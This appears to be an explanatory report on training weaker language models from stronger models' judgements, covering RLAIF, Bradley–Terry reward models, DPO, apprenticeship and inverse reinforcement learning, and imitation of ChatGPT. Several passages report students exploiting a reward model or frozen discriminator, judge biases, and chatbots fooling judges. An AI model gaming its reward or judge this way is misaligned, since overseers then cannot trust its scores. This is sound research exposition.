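# Learning from a Stronger Model's Judgements: Apprenticeship Learning in Training and Evaluating Weaker Models

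## What it means to learn from a stronger model's judgements

A small language model can improve by having a larger one judge its answers. In the simplest version, someone asks the small model the same question twice and gets two different answers. A large model reads both and picks the better one. The developers then adjust the small model so that it is a little more likely to write answers like the chosen one and a little less likely to write answers like the other. They repeat this over thousands of questions, without anyone having to write down a formula for a good answer.

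The idea comes from apprenticeship learning, in which a learner picks up a task from an expert's example without being told the expert's goal. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng applied this to a simulated driver in 2004. In this report, the expert is a model called the teacher, and the learner is a model called the student. The teacher is usually the stronger of the two, though researchers also study weak teachers of strong students.

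A preference label is a record that one of two outputs is better. It may keep the probability given to each output or only the winner. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a large model some instructions, a text such as a Reddit post, two candidate summaries, and a last line such as "Preferred Response=". They then measured how likely the model was to write "1" or "2" next. If it gave 60% to "1" and 40% to "2", that split was the label. The order of the summaries can sway the choice, so they asked again with the order reversed and averaged the two results.

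### Three jobs for a stronger model

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses strong models in three roles to train and evaluate a student model. The "teacher" writes answers for the student to copy. The "critic" chooses the answer it prefers from each pair, and the student trains on those choices. The "evaluator" compares the trained student's answers with another model's, on questions not used in training. The critic also teaches, so "training judge" and "evaluation judge" are clearer names for the last two roles.

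A demonstration, which is an answer written by the teacher, shows the student every word the teacher chose, perhaps several hundred, but not how the teacher would have rated any other answer. A comparison carries far less information. It gives one bit, recording which of two answers is better, or somewhat more if the label keeps a split such as 60/40 between them. But the answers compared can be the student's own, and the comparison includes an example of what to avoid. A training judge can also give a score. In one of Lee and colleagues' methods, the large model rates a single answer from 1 to 10. The researchers average the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it, then rescale the result and use it directly as the training signal.

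The evaluation judge's verdicts go to people, not to the student, commonly as a win rate, the share of comparisons that the student's answers win. People use such numbers to choose which model to keep or publish, so the evaluation judge shapes models indirectly. If the same model judges both training and evaluation, as Sharma and colleagues deliberately arranged to keep the two consistent, the win rate measures how well the student has learned that judge's preferences. That is a fair test of whether the training worked, but whether the answers are good depends on the quality of the judge.

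### Policies and rewards

The terms "reward" and "policy" come up often in this report. They come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works by trial and reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces them with the example of a thermostat that can turn a heater on or off. The thermostat earns a point of reward whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its policy is the rule by which it acts, such as "on below 70, otherwise off". It starts with a random policy, tries different actions, and shifts towards those that earned more reward.

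For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a whole answer. The policy π is the set of probabilities the model assigns to all the answers it might write, and π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with text y. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

A thermometer can show whether a thermostat has kept a room at 70 degrees, but no instrument can measure whether a letter of condolence is any good. For tasks like writing that letter, developers have to get the reward, or a substitute for it, from somebody's example or judgement.

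### Copying the teacher's answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does without a reward altogether. Developers collect prompts together with the teacher's answers and train the student to make those answers probable. For one example, the loss (the number that training tries to push down) is

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer, π is the student's policy and log is the natural logarithm. Since the probability of the answer is a product over tokens, the loss is a sum over them. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 90% it adds 0.11. The tokens of the prompt add nothing, so the student learns to write answers and not questions.

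People often call this distillation. Lambert distinguishes two senses of the word in *Lecture 7* of the textbook's accompanying course. Colloquially, it means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. In the older, technical sense, the student is trained to match the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, which gives it more information than the single token the teacher produced.

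*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, gives two reasons not to stop at SFT: good demonstrations are expensive, and qualities like politeness or tone have no single correct text to copy. People also often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

That last argument is about people, and Sharma and colleagues doubt that it applies to models. A model has to process both answers before it can compare them, which may take more computation than writing a new one. Language models are also often better at producing answers than at telling good ones from bad. If this is right, ease is a poor reason to ask a strong model for judgements when it could write the answers itself. A better reason would be that the student can learn from judgements of its own attempts, including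 bad ones.

### From comparisons to scores

Liu and colleagues give a real example of a pair of replies compared by a human annotator. Someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second reply. The label records that choice but not the reason for it, which could have been the name, the caution, or just the fuller reply. Any method that learns from such labels has to infer the judge's criteria from many pairs.

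The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as 105 and 104, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The model also assumes that all preferences fit on one scale, so it cannot represent a judge who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

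Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single score, r. They then fit the model to the labels. If A is the preferred answer, the loss for the pair is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), which is 0.31 when A scores one point above B and 1.31 when it scores one point below. For a 60/40 label in A's favor, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4.

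Once fitted, the reward model can score answers that the judge has not labelled. Lee and colleagues remark that fitting a reward model to a large model's labels is a form of distillation. The reward model learns the judge's preferences from those labels, and the small model then learns them indirectly by training against the reward model.

### The penalty for drifting

Reinforcement learning then goes round a loop. The student writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts the student's probabilities towards answers that scored well. Left to itself this tends to go wrong. The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, and a student that trains on nothing but the score can end up exploiting the places where the score is mistaken. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The student's training now tries to raise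 the average, over its own answers, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the current student, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, usually taken right after SFT. The logarithm is positive when π gives an answer a higher probability than π₀ does. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β controls how strongly the student is penalized for moving away from π₀.

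*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) builds on the fact that this problem has an exact solution. Under the best policy, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and A scores one point more than B, A ends up 2.7 times as likely as B with β = 1, and 7.4 times as likely with β = 0.5. With β = 0.1, A is about 22,000 times as likely, so a small β can make the policy almost always choose an answer that the judge only slightly prefers.

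### Direct preference optimization

The exact solution is no use as it stands, because the rescaling requires a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy: an answer's score is β times the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so that awkward term cancels. What remains is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the student on the labelled pairs with no separate reward model:

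DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β · log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected one. As before, π is the student, π₀ is its frozen starting point, and β sets the penalty for drifting from π₀. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on every pair is 0.69. Each update makes A more likely relative to B, and the update is larger for pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round.

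Because DPO's loss depends only on the relative probability of A and B, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B gives the same loss as halving A and cutting B to an eighth. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, and that the freed probability may go to text that appears in neither answer. Basic DPO also trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas the reinforcement-learning loop keeps scoring the student's current output.

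These formulas are the same whether a person or a model makes the judgements. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people judge and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. Sharma and colleagues use the name RLAIF even when the training algorithm is DPO, which has no reinforcement-learning loop. AI feedback is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more and one from a model costs less than a cent.

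### Passing the teacher, and inheriting its mistakes

Copying and preference learning set different limits on how good the student can become relative to the teacher. The SFT loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so perfect training produces a replica. The student might still surpass the teacher, for example if the developers removed the teacher's worst answers before training, but the loss itself doesn't push it to do so.

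To give a preference label, the teacher only has to recognise the better answer, not write it. If the student produces an answer better than the teacher's best, and the teacher can tell that it is better, training will push the student towards such answers. This seems to be the main theoretical reason to hope that a student can surpass its judge. This reason no longer holds when the judge can assess neither answer, because the label then reflects whatever else the judge bases its choice on.

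A teacher's random mistakes do limited harm. A tired human rater may lean one way today and another tomorrow, but much of that error cancels over enough labels. A model's mistakes are more likely to repeat. Suppose a judge treats extra length as worth one point of quality. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a longer answer then beats an equally good shorter one 73% of the time. Collecting more labels measures this bias more precisely but doesn't remove it, and the student learns to write longer answers.

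*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) and Lambert's textbook give the same rule of thumb, that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. The rule is rough because people share biases too, such as preferring answers that agree with them.

A blind spot is a kind of error that a judge systematically fails to notice. If the training judge has a blind spot, its labels don't train the student to stop making that error. If the evaluation judge has the same blind spot, the error doesn't lower the student's win rate, and finding it requires a different judge or a person who checks the answers.

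## Abbeel and Ng's apprentice driver

In Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), one of the authors acted as the expert and drove on a simulated highway for two minutes. A learning program then had to drive in the same style without being told what counted as driving well.

A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the curb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. A reward function needs a number for each of these, so that a program can work out how many extra lane changes a slightly longer following distance is worth. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they doubted they could choose those numbers confidently. In their experience, engineers tweaked the reward by hand until the behavior looked right. A driver's goal may be to maximize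 "personal happiness", but stating it that way doesn't help, because a program can't compute happiness from the positions of cars.

Most earlier programs of this kind learned to copy the expert's action in each situation. Replaying a recorded drive doesn't work on a highway, because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng reasoned that the driver's goal carries over from one drive to the next, so they had the program look for a reward that would explain the driving. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts with behavior and works back to a reward.

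### Matching the expert's features

The method assumes that the reward in any situation s is a weighted sum of k known features:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each feature φ is a number from 0 to 1. For example, a feature might be 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The designers choose the features, and only the weights w are unknown. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1.

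A policy π then has a list of "feature expectations", one for each feature:

μ(π) = average of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations the policy leads to, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later moments count for less. With γ = 0.9, a feature that is always on has an expectation of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's total reward is w·μ(π). Two drivers with the same feature expectations therefore earn the same total under every reward of this form, even if they never make the same move at the same moment.

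Now suppose that the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of the expert's, which are written μE. For any admissible weights,

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| = |w·(μ(π) − μE)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ 1 · ε

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The second holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 form a vector no longer than 1. The argument works for any such weights, so the learner comes within ε of the expert on the expert's real reward even if nobody finds out what that reward is.

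The true reward may be impossible to identify, because many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes any way of driving optimal. Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. They also noted that if a weighted sum of the features fits the true reward only approximately, the learner loses at most an amount proportional to the largest error in that fit.

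### Guess a reward, optimize it, repeat

The designers estimate μE by averaging over the recorded demonstrations. The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, with a length of at most 1, on which the expert beats the best of the learner's policies so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

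The reward guessed in step 2 is the one on which the expert outscores everything the learner has tried by the widest margin. In step 4 the learner does as well as it can on that reward, so the next guess has to reflect some other difference between the expert and the learner.

When the loop stops, the designers have a collection of policies. They can inspect them and pick one they like, or mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each trip and following it until the end. The feature expectations of a mix are the average of its members', weighted by the probability of choosing each policy. With the right probabilities, they are within ε of the expert's.

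Abbeel and Ng also gave a simpler "projection" version, which keeps track of one mix and uses the difference between the expert and that mix as the next weights. Take an invented case with two features, driving in the right lane and driving at top speed, and γ = 0.9. The expert has μE = (4, 1) and the learner's first policy has μ₀ = (1, 3), so

w₁ = μE − μ₀ = (3, −2), with a distance of √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.61

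This reward gives positive weight to the right lane and negative weight to speed. The expert scores 3·4 − 2·1 = 10 on it, and the learner scores −3. (The projection version doesn't scale the weights to length 1, but this doesn't change which policy is best.) The learner optimizes this reward and returns a policy with μ₁ = (5, 2), which scores 11. This policy beats the expert on the guessed reward, but it spends too much time in the right lane and still drives too fast.

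The algorithm next finds the point closest to the expert on the line from μ₀ to μ₁:

share of the new policy = (4, −1)·(3, −2) / (4² + 1²) = 14/17 ≈ 0.82

mix ≈ (1, 3) + 0.82 · (4, −1) ≈ (4.29, 2.18)

A car that follows the new policy on 82% of trips and the old one on the rest is about 1.21 from the expert, down from 3.61. The next weights are (4, 1) − (4.29, 2.18) ≈ (−0.29, −1.18). The right lane earned a reward in the first round and now carries a small penalty, because the mix uses that lane slightly more than the expert does. The weights changed even though the expert's preferences didn't, because they describe the remaining gap between expert and learner. It would therefore be a mistake to read either set as the expert's values.

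### How many rounds, and how many demonstrations

The paper's first theorem is that both versions stop after a number of rounds on the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

As long as the distance is above ε, each round cuts it by at least a fixed fraction. With 10 features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the formula in the proof guarantees a cut of only 0.05% per round. At that rate, it takes about 6,900 rounds to be sure of finishing, while the driving experiments used 30.

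The second theorem concerns the demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert's total with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

trajectories. With k = 10, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 20/0.01 = 2,000 and the second is the natural logarithm of 400, about 5.99. That makes about 12,000 trajectories. An ε of 1 isn't especially strict, since totals can run from −10 to 10, and halving it would quadruple the number.

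In the proof, half of ε covers error in estimating the expert's features, and the other half covers any distance remaining when the loop ends. The demonstrations are needed only to estimate k averages, so the number required grows only a little faster than the number of features and doesn't depend on how many situations a driver might meet. The figure of 12,000 is sufficient in the worst case, but Abbeel and Ng recorded only one trajectory for each driving style.

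### The gridworld and the highway

Their first experiment used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. Each region had a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, and 30% of attempted moves went in a random direction. The learner had one feature per region. It had access to the rules for movement but not the locations of the rewards, and it received demonstrations from an expert that acted optimally.

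The learner needed only a few expert trajectories to approach the expert's score, far fewer than three simpler methods did. One of these copied the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and moved at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region, either the expert's most common action there or a random choice in the expert's proportions, and never reached the expert's level. The scoring gave the new method an advantage, though, because Abbeel and Ng used the best policy in its collection as judged by the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have in real use.

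On the simulated highway, the car travelled at a fixed 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, so it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a collision. It could steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features recorded its position across the road and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. One author demonstrated five driving styles, some of them deliberately bad. For each style, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the authors then chose one policy by inspection.

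| Style demonstrated | Collisions, demonstrator | Collisions, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

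The percentages are the average value of the collision feature, roughly the share of time in contact with another car. The learner picked up every style, and the nasty learner hit cars slightly more often than its teacher. The algorithm's only information about whether collisions are bad came from the demonstrations.

In the last row, the demonstrator didn't care about other cars and was just staying in the middle lane. The learned reward nevertheless puts a positive weight on hitting them. That weight is small next to the 0.81 on the middle lane, but a program that optimized this reward in another setting might try to crash. The guarantee covers the feature totals in the setting of the demonstrations, but not the learned reward in a new setting.

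### The reward as a classifier

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, revisited the 2004 algorithm in a series of posts on the website Arbital. One of them, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, describes the guessed reward as a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. Step 2 trains the classifier to distinguish the expert from every policy the learner has produced so far. Step 4 trains the learner until the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng had already noted that step 2 is the same computation as a support vector machine, a standard classifier.

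This explains why the algorithm keeps all the old policies. Christiano noted that if the classifier trained only against the latest policy, the classifier and the learner could cycle indefinitely, with the learner replacing one habit that gives it away with another, then returning to the first.

A linear classifier can't separate two drivers whose feature averages agree, even if they drive very differently. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon pointed out more generally that apprenticeship learning can fail to imitate an expert because it considers only a restricted class of rewards. Their method also rewards the learner for passing as the expert, but it uses a more flexible classifier.

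*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to chatbots. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which returns text but not its probabilities. Another model, the discriminator, learned to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss used for ordinary reward models. The student then trained to raise its own score, and the discriminator kept learning as the student changed. When the researchers froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept updating it, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

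That discriminator saw only the student's latest answers. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) replaced half of the comparisons in each of its training batches with ones that used the student's answers from earlier in training. This precaution, much like the one in the 2004 algorithm, raised average scores by a modest 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points for two students and under three judges.

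### Is the expert's level a ceiling?

If the learner succeeds by being indistinguishable from the expert, its objective doesn't reward it for doing better than the expert. Christiano concluded that the 2004 framework "will never achieve a higher performance than the expert" and that it copies every quirk the linear features can measure.

The claim about quirks follows from the bound. A reward that puts a weight of 1 on a single feature, such as collisions, and 0 on the rest is admissible, so a learner within ε of the expert on every admissible reward is also within ε on collisions. The algorithm does not select for a habit that no feature records, and it cannot detect when that habit is missing.

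The ceiling also follows from the bound, which limits how far the mix can score above the expert as well as below, but doesn't limit each policy in the mix separately. In the two-feature example, suppose the true weights are (0.8, −0.2), so that the expert likes the right lane and mildly dislikes speed. The expert and the mix both score 3.0, while the first policy on its own scores 0.2 and the second scores 3.6. An average can't be higher than all of its members, so the collection always includes at least one policy as good as the mix, and sometimes one that is clearly better than the expert.

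The demonstrations don't settle which weights are right, so a learner can't tell from them which policy to pick. If the true weights were (−0.2, −0.8), the second policy would score −2.6 against the expert's −1.6. Designers who pick a policy by inspection are adding their own judgement. So Christiano's claim is slightly too strong for the whole collection, but it seems right about what a learner can get from the demonstrations alone.

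It also seems to hold for the chatbot version. Ma and colleagues proved that an ideal discriminator scores an answer, up to a constant, by the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving it divided by the student's, where the student is the one whose answers the discriminator trained on. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, and the student does the reverse. A discriminator trained on the student's current answers scores A higher than B by log 16, about 2.77. Once the student also gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, a discriminator trained on its new answers scores the two equally, so the scores no longer push the student to change. In line with this, the best student of Chi and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 52.1 on their main test, and its teacher scored 51.7. This is better read as a tie than a win, because they had chosen the saved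 version of the student with the highest score from the judge.

A model that imitates many people can outperform all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the data. They sampled its moves at low temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable move more often than the players in the data did. Different players rarely make the same blunder, so the most probable move tends to be sound. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds that a model can also draw on different experts for their different specialities, or combine their knowledge in ways that none of them did. None of this helps much when the model imitates a single driver who reliably cuts corners, because cutting corners is then the most probable move.

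### Beating the expert with outside knowledge

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire objected to the ceiling in 2007, observing in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". To remedy this, they let designers state which features are good. A designer may not know how much speed is worth compared with safety but still be sure that, other things being equal, fewer collisions are better. Syed and Schapire coded every feature so that more of it is better, which makes all the weights zero or positive, and scaled the weights to add up to 1.

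Learning then becomes a game. The apprentice chooses a mix of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst beside the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μE ]

The value of the game, v*, can't be negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it is the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The apprentice can then play the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the expert. If v* is above zero, the apprentice beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

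The two-feature example has this property if the right lane and speed are both known to be good. The policy at (5, 2) exceeds the expert at (4, 1) by 1 on each feature, so it scores exactly 1 higher under any admissible weights. The projection algorithm treated this surplus as an error and removed it by mixing policies.

Syed and Schapire solved the game with an algorithm that each round shifts weight towards the features on which the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The number of rounds it needs is proportional to log k, while the earlier bound was proportional to k log k. They compared it with the projection algorithm on a driving simulator with three speeds. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied that rate, while the new algorithm also drove at top speed but had 0.5 collisions per second. A "bad" expert drove slowly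 and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied this behaviour, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road.

Syed and Schapire also ran the new algorithm with no expert at all, and it again drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. So in the bad expert's case the demonstrations apparently contributed nothing, and the good driving came from what the designers had put into the features. Syed and Schapire note that designers who are unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative, but that doing this for every feature forces v* to zero and the apprentice goes back to mimicking the expert. A learner can beat its expert this way, but it needs information that the expert's behavior doesn't supply.

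### When the learner can't do what the expert does

The 2004 guarantee requires a learner that can optimize any reward in the class at least as well as the expert. Christiano gave an example of what can happen otherwise. A human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier learns to label whoever collects a star as human. A learner that trains to get stars may then score very few points, even if it could have scored as many as the human.

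How bad this is depends on which policy the developers keep. Suppose the human averages 6 points and 2 stars, and the learner can score anything from 0 to 10 points but never gets a star. The loop can match the 6 points with a mix of policies. The mix then differs from the human only in stars, so the next reward depends on stars alone, and a policy that scores no points does as well as any other under that reward. The mix still averages 6 points, but the newest policy could be useless. If the learner can occasionally reach a star by giving up points, the mix loses points as well. Christiano wrote in *Against mimicry* that the outcome depends on how a system approximates an objective it can't meet.

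The proposed fix is for the human expert to find the difference the classifier relies on, which in a linear model may be as easy as reading the weights, and remove it, in this case by no longer collecting stars. The classifier then trains again and finds another difference, and the process repeats. Christiano admitted that this gets much harder when the human and the program take different kinds of routes through the game.

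Another post, *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, distinguishes two approaches to copying an expert. A "liberal" learner tries to infer the expert's real goals and pursue them, even by very different means. It needs assumptions about what people might want and about the expert's limitations, or it would mistake a clumsy move for a deliberate one. A "conservative" learner tries to do at least as well as the expert by every standard in some large class, which in practice forces it to imitate closely. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm is conservative. Syed and Schapire's is closer to the liberal end, because ruling out negative weights shrinks the class of standards and so gives the learner more freedom to act differently from the expert.

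Christiano preferred the conservative kind because he did not trust inferred values to judge behavior very unlike the expert's. But this kind requires a person who can already do the task in much the same way. The proposed solution is bootstrapping, in which the expert works with a team of AI assistants and the learner imitates the assisted expert. A chess player, for example, might have assistants that evaluate moves or point out important features of the position. Copies of the improved learner then serve as the next assistants, so the expert improves along with the learner.

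*Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a version based on judgements, which is closer to AI feedback. A human overseer rates the actions an agent proposes, and may consult the agent when rating them. The overseer only has to rate a sample of the actions, since a model can learn from those ratings to predict the rest. The agent is little help at first, but as it learns, it and the overseer together make better judgements, which the agent then trains on.

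In 2016 this was still only a proposal. Christiano acknowledged that in some domains it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an expensive and unnecessary human in the loop. A convincing demonstration would have to show that the human added something.

### An expert who knows that someone is learning

None of these methods specifies how the expert should behave during the demonstration. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and colleagues (2016) argued that an expert who performs the task as if alone is usually a poor teacher.

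They began with a simpler problem. A robot that watches someone in the morning can learn that people want coffee, but it should want coffee for the person, not for itself. So they set up a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. Both then gain if the human teaches and the robot learns, so neither needs a separate instruction to do so.

In their example, the human first makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.49. A human who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. A robot that assumes the human behaves this way concludes that θ is below 0.5, guesses 0.25, and makes 90 staples,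 worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making one of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51 in total. Making two staples leads to 2 + 90 = 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ). Making one of each is therefore better when θ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, stays better up to 51/92 (about 0.55). An expert acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

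Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then simulated demonstrations on a grid with areas of high and low reward. The ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The instructive demonstrator chose a path that earned reward and had feature totals close to those the true reward would produce, so it visited other good areas on the way. Across 500 random rewards, with either 3 or 10 features, the robot did better on every measure after instructive demonstrations. However, the demonstrators were programs, which can be designed to teach as consistently as needed.

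People are less dependable, because someone demonstrating a task may or may not be trying to teach. A robot can read a demonstration literally, as an attempt to do the task, or as a lesson chosen to be informative. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proved that a robot expecting lessons from someone who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot learning from someone who is. For example, suppose a robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. A teacher would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so a robot that expects a lesson concludes that the grass is off limits. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was just walking. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even when the people were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

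For years researchers could solve such games only when they had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The assistant watches a player, predicts what the finished house will look like, and plans its help accordingly. If it builds a wall too high and the player knocks off one block, it removes the rest of the extra blocks. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

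Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in the same way, with one language model playing a user with a task in mind and another judging at the end whether the chatbot completed it. A chatbot that fooled the simulated user without completing the task would get no reward unless it also fooled the judge.

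## Open chatbots trained on GPT-4's answers and preferences

In 2023 the best chatbots were closed. People could send questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and keep the answers, but they couldn't download or inspect the models. Open models such as Meta's LLaMA were weaker, and fine-tuning them on a closed model's answers was a cheap way to improve them. Vicuna was built this way, and its developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

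### Copying ChatGPT's answers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models*, tested claims of this kind. They started with base models, which had learned to continue text but not to chat. These were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion. They trained them on ChatGPT replies that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the sharing site ShareGPT. The largest training set had 150 million tokens.

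At first the results impressed the researchers. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers also tried GPT-4 as a rater, and its ratings showed the same trends but favored ChatGPT somewhat more.

Tests with correct answers gave a different picture. The researchers used an exam covering many subjects, a set of factual questions, programming problems and school math problems. Training on the ShareGPT mixture improved the models on none of them and lowered some scores. More imitation data didn't help either, though a larger base model did. The results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on factual questions, and on a further test of summarizing news, show how much the choice of training data mattered:

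| Model | Factual questions (% correct) | News summaries (overlap with a reference) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B, no imitation | 20 | 27.3 |
| Trained on broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 | 30.7 |
| Trained on ChatGPT's output for that task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | 39.9 |

Training on only 6,000 task-specific examples for factual questions closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT. So a student could learn a narrow skill from copied answers, but it didn't gain ChatGPT's general ability from a broad sample of conversations.

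The imitation model did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. Imitation training also raised the share of answers in an authoritative tone from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, a user asks how one reinforcement-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both reply with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation model's is wrong throughout.

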